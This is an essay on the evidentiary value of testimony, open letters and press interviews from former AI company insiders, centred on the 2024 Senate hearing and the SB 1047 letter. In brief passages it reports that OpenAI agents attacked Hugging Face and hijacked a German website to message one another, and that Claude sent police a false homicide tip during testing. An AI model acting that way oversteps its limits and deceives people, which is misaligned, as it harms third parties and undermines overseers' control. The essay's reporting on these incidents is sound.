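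The politicians' reactions are better documented. Elizabeth Warren came out saying that only the last few minutes remained to gain meaningful control of AI agents. Kennedy thought that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be serious, but that Congress was not ready to attempt a global solution. These reactions show that the speakers made an impression, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed anyone's mind. By 4 September, for example, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*), so the briefing cannot have prompted it.

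Private sessions have legitimate uses. Someone who knows of an unfixed security weakness should not describe it on camera, and members may ask more basic questions when nobody is filming. Neither reason requires the organisers to keep the speakers' evidence secret indefinitely. They could publish the slides and a list of questions afterwards, with sensitive details removed.

### What is left for a witness to reveal

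In 2024, William Saunders told the Senate something OpenAI had not announced: hundreds of its employees could have stolen its most advanced models. The witnesses of 2026 spoke largely about events that companies had already disclosed. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company acknowledged the attack before anyone testified. None of New York's three witnesses worked at OpenAI at the time.

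Coxon added his judgement that the attack would have been "a federal felony if a human had done it". His warning about AI systems that improve themselves also followed a trend that Anthropic, his former employer, had published. In September the company estimated that its Claude models were leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

Companies have kept publishing such material. Four days after the New York hearing, Anthropic reported several kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude during internal testing, including a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Anthropic said the effects outside the company were minimal.

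Reports like these leave room for dispute about what an incident means. The campaigner Nathan Calvin has criticised a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents involving Claude were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Zvi Mowshowitz includes this criticism in a list of Calvin's complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, along with the claim that the company later walked the letter back. A misconfigured test and a model with bad aims call for different laws, but a legislator who knows only that a break-in occurred cannot tell which was the cause. A former employee who had worked on the model or the test could help, but one who knows only the published report has little advantage over an outside expert.

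In July 2026, current employees of AI companies also took a position on where the industry was heading by signing the petition "Pacing the Frontier", but they did not have to answer a committee's questions.

Companies still do not disclose everything. In May 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. According to Irwin, OpenAI officials knew about this for weeks and kept it quiet until Reuters reported it in September. The press, rather than a witness at a hearing, also broke the story of the researchers OpenAI had fired for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents, which first appeared in *The Wall Street Journal*. Those researchers may know more about such incidents than any of the former employees who spoke in New York, but press accounts of the hearing do not mention testimony from any of them.

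## What does testimony add to what a journalist could have printed?

Without any hearing, reporters learned about the hacked German website and the researchers OpenAI had fired. Much of what Helen Toner told the Senate in 2024 had already appeared in the press. Testimony can still be more useful to an official than a press interview. A witness who knowingly lies to Congress commits a crime, members can question the witness and demand records from the company, and the law protects the witness from some lawsuits.

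| | Press interview | Open letter | Sworn testimony to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for lying | No criminal penalty; a defamation suit is possible | Usually the same as for an interview | Up to five years in prison for a knowing falsehood that matters to the inquiry |
| Questioning by others | A journalist, with time to check and to ask the company for a reply | None | Committee members, in short rounds |
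| Protection of the speaker | The journalist can keep the source's name secret | Signers can stay anonymous | Protection from defamation claims over the testimony; protection from contract claims is clearest under subpoena |
| Power to compel documents | None | None for the signers, though the official who receives the letter may have it | The committee can issue subpoenas |
| Permanence of the record | The outlet's archive | A web page, for as long as someone maintains it | The official hearing record |
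| Who chose the speaker | The journalist, or a source who came forward | The signers themselves | Mostly the committee's chair |

A reporter can work on a story for months and check an account with other people who were there. Nobody checks an open letter this way before its signers publish it, but the signers can choose their own words and show how many people agree with them.

### What the oath punishes

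Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses at the 2024 hearing, which Hawley has said is the Judiciary Committee's normal practice. Sworn testimony is subject to the main perjury statute (18 U.S.C. § 1621), which punishes a person under oath who wilfully states something material that he or she "does not believe to be true". The Congressional Research Service's guide *False Statements and Perjury* describes the statute as covering any federal matter on which someone gives information under oath or penalty of perjury.

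Section 1001 punishes knowing and wilful false statements to the federal government, whether or not the speaker took an oath. The Congressional Research Service's *Perjury Under Federal Law* (2014) calls this offence "a kind of perjury not under oath". In most cases it carries the same five-year maximum sentence as perjury, and the Service's 2018 summary says it applies to congressional hearings.

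But in the legislative branch, section 1001 covers only administrative matters, such as claims for payment, and investigations or reviews that a committee or other congressional body conducts under its own authority. It probably doesn't cover exaggeration in a letter urging a senator to support a bill. A defence lawyer might also argue that a hearing about possible legislation is neither an investigation nor a review. Section 1621 has no such limit, so an oath removes some of the doubt. The letters on SB 1047 and on OpenAI's restructuring were unsworn and went to state officials, so neither federal statute gave their readers any assurance.

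Neither offence covers an honest mistake, an opinion or a forecast that turns out to be wrong. William Saunders put the odds that someone would build a catastrophically dangerous system by late 2027 at 10% or more. If nobody does, he will not have committed perjury, because he only had to believe his own estimate. But he also said he could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and taken GPT-4. He was in a position to know whether that was true, and he would have risked prosecution if he had made it up.

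A witness can also mislead a committee without breaking the perjury law, so the value of an oath depends on how well the witness is questioned. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of a film producer who was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true but concealed that he had had one too. The Court said it was the questioner's job to notice an evasive answer and press for a better one.

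Prosecutors rarely charge anyone with lying to Congress. They have to prove what the speaker believed, and Congress can only refer the matter to the Justice Department. The best-known recent cases involve political figures. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to lying in a written statement to two congressional committees. James Comey, a former FBI director, faced charges in September 2025. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Risky Fifth* (2026), notes that the case ended in dismissal almost immediately but still took "a political and financial toll".

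A former employee of an AI company who lies under oath faces little risk of prison unless the lie is blatant and someone has documents that prove it. The oath may mainly make witnesses, and the lawyers who help them prepare, more careful about what the witnesses claim to know.

### Hawley's question about Altman

An exchange between Hawley and Toner at the 2024 hearing shows some of that care. Hawley wanted to know whether Sam Altman had told the subcommittee the truth in 2023, so he read out a passage in which Altman said that OpenAI made significant efforts to build safety into its systems at all levels. Before releasing any new system, Altman said, the company conducted "extensive testing", brought in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", improved the model's behaviour and put "robust" safety and monitoring systems in place. Hawley asked Toner whether, in her experience,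 that was accurate.

Toner had helped to fire Altman ten months earlier and had reason to say no, but she replied that the company's activities could be accurately described that way. She then explained why this should not reassure anyone. A company that makes a commitment has to put it into words, she said, and later has to make many detailed decisions about what the words require, including who receives which information and when, who is in the room for a decision, and when the safety team gets involved.

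Hendrix's transcript shows that Altman's statement committed OpenAI to little. "Extensive" doesn't specify a number of days or tests. An "independent audit" could examine a whole system or one narrow risk, and nothing in the passage required OpenAI to delay a release if the auditors found a problem. Prosecutors would find it very hard to prove a statement this vague false.

Toner could have given a journalist the same answer, but at the hearing she gave it under oath, to the same subcommittee that had heard Altman's statement. She was a former director who had fallen out with Altman, yet she declined to call his statement false. Her concession makes the rest of her testimony more credible. It also gives OpenAI a fair point in its defence, which a reporter writing about safety failures might have left out.

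Hawley asked Toner for her general impression of OpenAI's safety procedures. Altman's promise concerned what OpenAI did before it released a system, but a few minutes earlier Toner had described a case in which OpenAI's partner Microsoft released one. It would have been more useful to ask whether Altman's assurances were meant to cover Microsoft's releases too, and whether OpenAI had any way to enforce them.

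### The GPT-4 release in India

Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India became public in June 2024, through the *New York Times* article that accompanied the Right to Warn letter. Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had tried out the model there without approval from its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. Microsoft denied the claim but later reversed its denial.

Kokotajlo attached his name to the allegation in an interview, which gave Microsoft a specific claim to answer. Microsoft's retraction of its denial probably did more to establish the facts than anything that followed, because a company has little reason to retract a true denial. Neither the interview nor the retraction involved an oath, a subpoena or a hearing.

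In August, Saunders and Kokotajlo repeated the claim in their letter on SB 1047. They offered no new evidence, but they added the argument that the incident showed voluntary safety procedures fail under commercial pressure. They sent the letter to people who were about to decide whether to make such procedures compulsory. However, they used the incident against OpenAI even though Microsoft had made the release. That is fair only if OpenAI could have prevented the release or if it responded badly afterwards, and the letter did not show either.

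Toner's testimony in September made the claim part of a Senate record and put the number of users in the tens of thousands. She was on OpenAI's board at the time of the release, so she may have had direct knowledge of it. But she described the incident as something the press had reported, probably because of her confidentiality obligations. This weakens the effect of the oath, because she swore that the press had reported the incident, not necessarily that it had happened.

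Toner was less guarded when Hawley followed up. He quoted her earlier statement that Altman had given OpenAI's board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and asked her to elaborate. She replied that one of the processes she had in mind was the Deployment Safety Board, and she referred to "this breach by Microsoft" as a fact, without mentioning the press.

That answer connected the India release to the breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors who fired him, which neither the August letter nor the June complaint had done. But it left out the most important part, and Hawley did not ask about it: what Altman had told the directors about the safety board, when he had told them, and whether he knew about the release at the time. The answer left open two quite different accusations, that Altman described the review process as stronger than it was or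 that he failed to mention that Microsoft had bypassed it.

If the two companies set up a board to approve releases, they probably kept records of what it approved, which could help settle the matter. The subcommittee could have asked both companies for those records, but no senator at the hearing proposed doing so.

### Protection from lawsuits

Blumenthal told Toner that he knew there were limits on what she could discuss in public and was "very respectful" of them. Whether a company could enforce such limits against a congressional witness depends partly on how the witness came to testify.

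The most relevant recent case comes from outside AI. In 2021 Tatiana Spottiswoode testified to a congressional committee about sexual misconduct by Zia Chishti, her former employer, after an arbitrator had found her allegations credible. According to Daily Pakistan's *US appeals court upholds dismissal of Zia Chishti’s defamation case*, her testimony contributed to a law that ended compulsory arbitration of workplace sexual assault and harassment claims. Chishti sued her for defamation and for breaching her confidentiality obligations.

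He lost on appeal in July 2026. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2026), held that District of Columbia law gives a privilege to witnesses who give information to a legislative body. The privilege defeated his defamation claim over the testimony and his related contract claim. The contract ruling matters more to former employees of AI companies, because they are more likely to have signed a confidentiality agreement than to have defamed anyone.

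Spottiswoode and her lawyer had also spoken to a newspaper and posted on social media. They won on those statements too, but Daily Pakistan reports that this was because the court treated them as opinion or found that other legal privileges applied. Those defences depend on what a person said and in what setting, so a former employee who repeats testimony in an interview cannot assume that the same protection applies.

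The ruling does not settle whether a witness who testifies voluntarily is protected. Daily Pakistan says the privilege applied because Spottiswoode was answering a subpoena in connection with pending legislation. The court described the privilege as one for people who communicate information to a legislature, which might be broad enough to include invited witnesses. But a company could argue that a volunteer, unlike a subpoenaed witness, chose to break a contract.

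Two other decisions from the same court that month show that a subpoena leaves a witness little choice. Ralph de la Torre, a hospital executive, did not attend a Senate committee's hearing in September 2024. The committee had told him that he could appear and decline particular questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves (D.C. Circuit, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *D.C. Circuit Reaffirms That Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026) explains that he could not use that right to stay away altogether. The court also upheld the conviction of Peter Navarro, a former White House adviser, for contempt of Congress. He had ignored a subpoena because he believed that the president's right to keep advice confidential excused him. The court held that a mistaken belief of this kind was no defence, according to Baker McKenzie's *United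 States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026).

Neither case involved a confidentiality agreement with an employer, but such an agreement is a weak reason to refuse to answer Congress. King & Spalding's *Quite a Privilege* (2026) reports that Congress has for decades claimed the right to override even attorney-client privilege, although its committees routinely respect it. A committee that takes this view is unlikely to excuse a witness from answering because of a private contract.

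This gives willing witnesses a reason to ask for what lawyers call a "friendly subpoena". Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified to the New York City Council under subpoena in 2026, which may have helped them in the same way, although their position would be governed by New York law rather than the District of Columbia's. At the 2024 Senate hearing, Blumenthal could have proposed a subpoena for Toner's fuller account or heard it in private. He accepted the limits, and she answered mostly from public reports.

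### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams testified despite an order that, by her account, forbade her to. A former New Zealand diplomat, she worked at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir about the company. At Meta's request, an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties agree to use instead of a court, ordered her not to promote the book or criticise the company. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement she had signed when she left. Meta says she also agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payment, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

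On 9 April 2025, Wynn-Williams appeared before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, which Hawley chaired. She wrote in her prepared statement (2025) that the order was "so expansive that it prohibits me from speaking with Members of Congress". Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing (2025) shows that Wynn-Williams testified at Hawley's invitation. If she was right about what the order covered, she took a legal risk by testifying without the protection that a subpoena might have given her.

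The senators described that risk differently. Hawley said she faced a $50,000 penalty every time she mentioned Facebook in public, even if what she said was true. Senator Chuck Grassley, citing her lawyers, said the penalty applied to each disparaging remark. TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"* (2026) gives a maximum of $50,000 for each breach, which is closer to Grassley's version.

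Wynn-Williams accused Meta of working "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build censorship tools, of being willing to give the Chinese government access to users' data, and of lying to Congress about it. Much of her story was already in her book. The hearing added to the book because Hawley had internal company documents and could compare them with what Facebook's executives had told other senators.

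Hawley's clearest example was Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident living in the United States, whose Facebook page the company took down in 2017. Later that year, Senator Marco Rubio asked Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch, whether the Chinese government had pressured the company to block the account. Stretch said under oath that it had not, and that Facebook had handled a report about the account through its regular procedures. Hawley then displayed notes of a meeting at which a Chinese official had asked Facebook to deal with the page. The notes listed possible responses, from doing nothing to doing more than the official expected. Hawley asked whether Stretch's answer was "an outright lie", and Wynn-Williams said it was.

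If the notes are genuine, they show there was pressure, so they contradict Stretch's answer. They don't show that Stretch knew about the meeting, which a prosecutor would have to prove. They also don't establish that Facebook removed the page because of the request, although the sequence of events makes that plausible. Wynn-Williams could say that the answer was false, but her agreement that it was a lie is not evidence of what Stretch knew.

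Blumenthal raised a second statement, Zuckerberg's 2018 answer to a senator who had asked whether Facebook would comply with Chinese demands for censorship. Zuckerberg said that because China had blocked Facebook since 2009, the company was "not in a position to know exactly" how the government would apply its rules. Wynn-Williams called this inaccurate, since Facebook had by then been talking to Chinese officials for four years and had let them test a censorship tool. Her account makes the answer look misleading, though the word "exactly" could still make it literally true.

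Nobody from Meta was there to defend the company, which mattered most when the dispute was over wording. By Wynn-Williams's own account, Meta had said that week that it did not operate its services in China. Hawley restated this as a claim that Meta did no business there, and Wynn-Williams rejected that claim by citing $18.3 billion in Chinese revenue. That figure does not disprove Meta's statement, because a company can sell advertising to Chinese firms without offering Facebook to people in China. She also testified that the company had launched Oculus, its virtual reality business, in China in 2014, which is a better answer to what Meta had said.

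Even under oath, Wynn-Williams went beyond what she had seen. She told the senators that Meta's AI model, Llama, had contributed significantly to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system. She had left the company more than five years before it released Llama, and when Hawley pressed her, she said the connection was "widely reported". She was more careful about the briefings on AI that she said Facebook had given Chinese officials. When asked whether these had happened once or regularly, she said it would be a good subject for the committee to investigate.

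Meta told reporters that her claims were false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025). Meta had earlier called the book a mix of old news and false accusations. The day after the hearing, Hawley asked Zuckerberg in a letter to testify at a second one (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025). Grassley, Hawley and Senator Marsha Blackburn later complained that Meta's answers to their enquiries were incomplete, according to *Social Media Addiction Bellwether in Jury's Hands, Senate Judiciary Calls out Meta*, a newsletter item from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies.

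In July 2026, fifteen months after the hearing, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again. He asked Meta to list any facts in her testimony that it disputed and explain why, and he pointed out that Meta had not obtained a ruling that anything she said was false (*Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026). His office's announcement presents the arbitration as retaliation for her testimony. Meta's continued pursuit of the case might be retaliation, but the original order cannot have been, because Hawley's letter dates it to March 2025, before she testified.

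Testifying did not free her to speak elsewhere. In 2026 she sat silently on stage at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales, while others discussed her book. She sued in June, arguing that Meta had violated her right to free speech, as Berg (2026) reports in *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. On 4 September a federal judge in California rejected her challenge to the order because she had taken part in the arbitration for more than a year before going to court. Atkins (2026) covers the decision in *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*.

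Her case is a warning to insiders at AI companies who still have non-disparagement agreements. A committee can let them testify in public, but it cannot cancel those agreements or pay their lawyers.

### Short questions and friendly committees

Committees often make poor use of their power to question people. At the 2024 hearing, senators had five-minute rounds, which included the witnesses' answers. Senator John Kennedy cut David Evan Harris off with "Yes or no, please", because he had other topics to cover. Blumenthal left partway through to vote, and Blackburn apologised that there were so many hearings that day. Wynn-Williams's hearing had longer, eight-minute rounds, which allowed Hawley to go through documents line by line.

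In court, a lawyer for the other side can cross-examine a witness and look for mistakes. The 2024 hearing had no such lawyer, and more time would not have changed that. No senator asked Saunders when OpenAI's access controls had been so weak, how he knew, or whether the company had since fixed the problem. A lawyer for OpenAI would have asked all three questions. A good reporter would have asked them too, and then called the company.

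The senators had little reason to press the witnesses hard, because most senators already agreed with them. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted support for their draft framework. Five senators spoke before Wynn-Williams gave her opening statement, and all five took her side. Some later questions contained the answers, so she only had to confirm them.

A committee's chair largely decides who testifies. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, 2023) used data on more than 74,000 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, and found that partisan considerations can affect how much committees turn to outsiders for information and which outsiders they choose. AI divided the parties less than most subjects in 2024. Blumenthal and Hawley worked together across party lines, but a bipartisan committee can still choose witnesses who favour its bill.

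The 2024 witnesses disagreed about AGI, but none of them told the senators that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. Senate committees choose their witnesses, just as journalists choose their sources. But a company that dislikes an article can give its side to another newspaper the same day, while a company that dislikes testimony cannot hold its own Senate hearing.

Written questions after a hearing can make up for some of these weaknesses. Senators or their staff could have asked Saunders for the dates of the security problems, asked Toner what Altman had told the board, and sent both answers to OpenAI for comment. The Senate Judiciary Committee's page for the hearing links to the four witnesses' written statements but not to any answers to written questions.

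## Which of their claims were first-hand, new and checkable?

In his opening statement to the Senate in September 2024, William Saunders said that he could have stolen GPT-4 while working at OpenAI and that the company's newest model had won a gold medal in a programming contest. He knew the first from his own job. He had left seven months before OpenAI announced the new model, so he presumably learned about the medal from public sources. He made both claims under oath, and senators had no easy way to tell which one drew on inside knowledge.

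The table sorts ten factual claims from that hearing and from the August letter on SB 1047, which Saunders wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo. It leaves out forecasts, which need different treatment.

| Claim | Speaker's access | Already public? | Company's answer | Outside support | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of OpenAI employees could have stolen GPT-4 (Saunders) | First-hand | Apparently not | No direct reply found | None | OpenAI has tightened access to its models |
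| Departing staff had to give up criticism or lose equity (Saunders, letter) | First-hand | Yes, May 2024 | Admitted the terms and dropped them | Company documents | OpenAI released former staff |
| OpenAI set release dates first and safety work afterwards (Saunders) | Unclear; he worked in research | In part | Denied taking shortcuts on GPT-4o | Press report on GPT-4o | OpenAI dropped one release over safety in 2026 |
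| The Superalignment team struggled to get resources (Saunders) | First-hand until February 2024 | Yes, May 2024 | Did not answer press questions | Jan Leike; about six anonymous sources | OpenAI had already closed the team |
| OpenAI rushed GPT-4o out a day before a Google event (Toner) | None; she had left the board | Yes | Denied taking shortcuts | Public dates; press report | No new evidence found |
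| Microsoft released GPT-4 in India without approval (Toner, letter) | At OpenAI or on its board | Yes, June 2024 | Microsoft denied it, then withdrew the denial | Microsoft's reversal | No new evidence found |
| OpenAI had a major security breach (letter) | Employees at the time | Yes, July 2024 | Defended its security work | Two anonymous sources | No new evidence found |
| OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns (letter) | Second-hand | Yes, June 2024 | Denied it | The colleague's own account | Still disputed |
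| o1 showed steps towards biological weapons risk (Saunders) | None | Yes, September 2024 | OpenAI's own finding | None needed | OpenAI gave a later model a higher rating |
| o1 won a programming gold medal (Saunders) | None | Yes, September 2024 | OpenAI's own result, with conditions | None found | A later model did it under normal limits |

Only the claim about access controls is clearly both first-hand and new, and outsiders have had less help checking it than any of the other claims.

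### Who could have taken GPT-4?

Saunders was well placed to know how easily staff could reach OpenAI's models. Writing on LessWrong as William_S, he says he used language models to find mistakes in other language models, and later managed four people who studied what goes on inside them. That research requires access to a model's internals, which a public chatbot doesn't provide. Although he was not a security specialist, he would have known what he himself could access.

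The claim also seems to have been new. TIME interviewed Saunders in June 2024, and the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about*, described a long conversation with him in August. Neither mentions the weakness. Saunders's own post of 30 August, *Principles for the AGI Race*, explains at length why he left but doesn't mention it either. He may still have mentioned it before the hearing in one of his podcast interviews that summer, which include Center for Humane Technology's *William Saunders on Silence, Safety, and the Right to Warn* (2024).

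The closest written hint is in the August letter, where he and Kokotajlo mentioned "a series of other internal security concerns" without a link or an example. If they meant the access controls, the letter gave California's governor a much vaguer account than the senators heard less than four weeks later.

A break-in at OpenAI in early 2023 does not confirm Saunders's claim, which was about people who already worked there and the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, reports that a hacker got into the company's messaging system and took details of its technology from a staff discussion forum, but did not reach those systems. Still, the two weaknesses could have made each other worse, since an intruder who took over an employee's account might have been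 able to go wherever that employee could.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Saunders directly, but it had already described its defences in June 2024, in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. It said staff needed approval from more than one person to open the storage that holds model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want), and that their permission expired unless they renewed it. Controls like these could have closed the gap Saunders described, and he had left four months before OpenAI published its account, so both accounts could be true.

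OpenAI has tightened access further since then. AiNews, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says the company limited which employees could see or discuss sensitive projects, notably while developing o1. In August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was "further controlling access to model weights". Neither step confirms that the old controls were weak, because a company may strengthen controls that were already adequate.

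The best reason to believe Saunders is that many people could contradict him. He described a weakness that hundreds of colleagues could have exploited, so some of them would have known if he had invented it, and apparently none has publicly said he did. Their silence is only modest evidence, because confidentiality agreements discourage staff from either confirming or denying such a claim, although OpenAI itself was free to deny it.

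### Claims that reporters had already published

Saunders had first-hand knowledge of the exit agreements because he had signed one. He told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions of dollars for giving an interview, even though OpenAI had said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. No claim in the table has better support. Willison records that the reporter Kelsey Piper had seen the document, and OpenAI soon admitted using its terms. By September the senators could have learned all this from the news.

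In his August post, Saunders made a point that was missing from the early reports. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advised the chief executive on whether a model was safe enough to release. Under the old terms, Saunders wrote, the company could have fired a member who objected and then pressed that person to agree not to discuss the dispute with the public or the government. He did not say that this had happened, but the possibility made the terms a concern for officials as well as employees, because officials might never hear about a bad decision.

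The Superalignment team's shortage of resources was public too. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said it never got close to that. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between reviews, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests.

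Five of those sources said the shortage grew worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had faced it from the beginning. A source also told Kahn that OpenAI had never explained how it would count the 20%. It might have meant an equal share every year, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant the latter, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team in May 2024, although it is hard to see how it could have kept the promise afterwards.

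Saunders's sworn Senate testimony was milder, since he spoke only of a struggle for resources and did not mention the 20%. It still adds to Kahn's story, because he worked on the team and gave his name, which Kahn's sources were afraid to do. But Saunders could have been one of those anonymous sources, so counting him as an additional witness may mean counting the same person twice.

OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions, but Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's public criticism in a post. They thanked him and described their plans for safety, favouring tests of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. According to Kahn, they did not say that Leike's team had received enough computing power. The company's quarterly budgets would show whether it had.

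It is less clear how Saunders knew that OpenAI chose its release dates before deciding how much safety work to do. He did not say he had ever prepared a product for launch, and he may have seen this happen to colleagues or heard about it from them. He also did not name a product, so nobody could compare his description with a particular release.

Toner did name one launch, GPT-4o, which took place after she had left the board. It is easy to confirm that OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's conference opened. The timing does not show that OpenAI chose the date to get ahead of Google, or that it tested the model less thoroughly as a result.

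The evidence on testing comes from a *Washington Post* report, which The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years* summarises. OpenAI had apparently completed its safety tests in one week, and some employees were unhappy about it. The company said it had taken "no shortcuts in our safety process" and had tested the model extensively. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could have run many tests in a week and still left staff too little time to deal with the results. Saunders had also left by then, so neither witness saw the launch from inside. In 2026 OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, so it does not always put its schedule first.

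### What Saunders said about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, five days before the hearing. Both of Saunders's claims about the model can be traced to material the company had published.

Saunders's claim that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat closely follows the o1 system card, the report on safety tests in which OpenAI rated the model's risk in this area "medium". OpenAI wrote that the risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal, and that the model did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat because they would still need laboratory skills. Saunders left these limits out of his opening statement, but he did say "experts", and later in the hearing he described models that could help novices as something OpenAI was not ready for.

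The claim was therefore accurate, and a Senate aide could have confirmed it in minutes. But its credibility came from OpenAI's published tests rather than inside knowledge, and a scientist who had never worked at the company could have read the same passage to the senators.

The gold medal needed more explanation than Saunders gave it. The contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for secondary-school students. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), reports that the company trained o1 further in programming and tested the resulting model on that year's six problems. Under the students' conditions, with ten hours in total and up to 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. It passed the gold-medal threshold, with about 362 points, only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions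 per problem.

The difference matters because each submission is another chance to find a program that passes the contest's tests, and no student gets anywhere near 10,000. By leaving out the conditions, Saunders overstated what the model could do. None of the senators asked about them, and The Decoder repeated his words without them. The error would have been easy to catch, since the figures were in the announcement he was describing.

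A later model did what Saunders had described. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that o3, the successor to o1, passed the gold threshold on the same problems with the normal limit of 50 submissions and no special preparation for the contest. Saunders was wrong about o1, but o3's result supports his larger point that these systems were improving quickly.

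### Where the August letter got its charges

Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo, signed *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, but it relies mainly on published sources. It supports its five charges with links to six news articles, Altman's written testimony to the Senate and Leike's posts on X. The letter and a newspaper report of the same charge are therefore not two independent sources.

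The letter's charge about GPT-4 in India links to a *New York Times* article from June 2024, but the newspaper's source for that claim was Kokotajlo, who also signed the letter. The link therefore doesn't provide independent confirmation. The NZ Herald, which carried what appears to be the same article, lists Saunders as another member of the group behind it.

A repeated phrase can look like several separate judgements. Leike wrote in May that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In June Saunders told TIME that the questions he cared about were "taking a backseat to releasing the next new shiny product", and in August the letter quoted Leike's version. Leike had been Saunders's manager, so they may well have reached the same conclusion from the same events, but it is still one team's view of the company.

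The weakest charge is that OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. The letter links to an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo after the 2023 break-in. In it, he argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China's government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes him as saying that the company gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He said the stated reason was that he had leaked other information, but he believed the real reason was political.

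OpenAI's spokesperson told the *New York Times* that Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation". Saunders and Kokotajlo linked to that article, published seven weeks before the letter, as evidence of the break-in, but they left out the denial and stated Aschenbrenner's version as fact. A copy of the warning could show that OpenAI disciplined him over the memo, but not why the company later fired him.

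An endorsement from someone who was there is stronger evidence than one from a stranger, though how much stronger depends on the charge. Saunders's and Kokotajlo's signatures make the charge about the break-in more believable, because both men worked at OpenAI in April 2023, when executives told staff about it at a company meeting. If the newspaper had got the story badly wrong, they would probably have known, and they would have had good reason not to repeat it under their own names.

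Saunders's and Kokotajlo's signatures add no evidence about the Bing chatbot, because its threats to users were already public. They add little about the firing, because Saunders had left about two months earlier, Kokotajlo was leaving around the same time, and neither claimed to know how OpenAI had reached its decision.

The signers also had something to lose. Saunders had told TIME about the risk to his equity, and someone in that position has reason to avoid statements that a company could disprove. But both men wanted the bill to pass, and people who already think a company is reckless may too readily believe a damaging story about it. Their endorsement shows that two former employees found these reports believable and were willing to say so. An official who wanted a date, a document or another witness would still have had to look elsewhere.

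Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to colleagues going public with their fears. In June he wrote that the Right to Warn letter was "a massive crack" in the trust that safety work depends on, TIME reports. In the remarks TIME quotes, he did not say that any of their allegations were false.

### What the letter left out

Both men had more specific things to say than they put in the letter. Four days after the letter's date, Fortune (2024) published an interview in which Kokotajlo said that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. In the letter, they wrote only that prominent researchers had left. The head count is more useful because OpenAI could confirm or correct it. But Kokotajlo had left in April, so he probably got the latest figure from former colleagues.

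Saunders's post of 30 August contains a better example. He described a discussion inside OpenAI about the preparedness framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. He wrote that the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at "Critical", the highest level of risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation where he would want to release one.

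Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should promise not to release systems at the two highest risk levels, High and Critical, unless it could reduce the risk. OpenAI made the promise, and Saunders gave it some credit. He remained uneasy because the chief executive would decide whether a system was safe enough and could overrule the Safety Advisory Group. By the time he wrote, many or all of the people who had spoken up in that discussion had left.

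This account was first-hand, and OpenAI's drafts and records of the discussion could confirm or refute it. It also concerned what a company would do with a system it knew to be dangerous if the law did not restrict its choices, a question legislators were considering at the time. Saunders did not include the account in the letter or in his Senate testimony. He had published it more than two weeks before he testified, so confidentiality does not explain why he left it out of the testimony.

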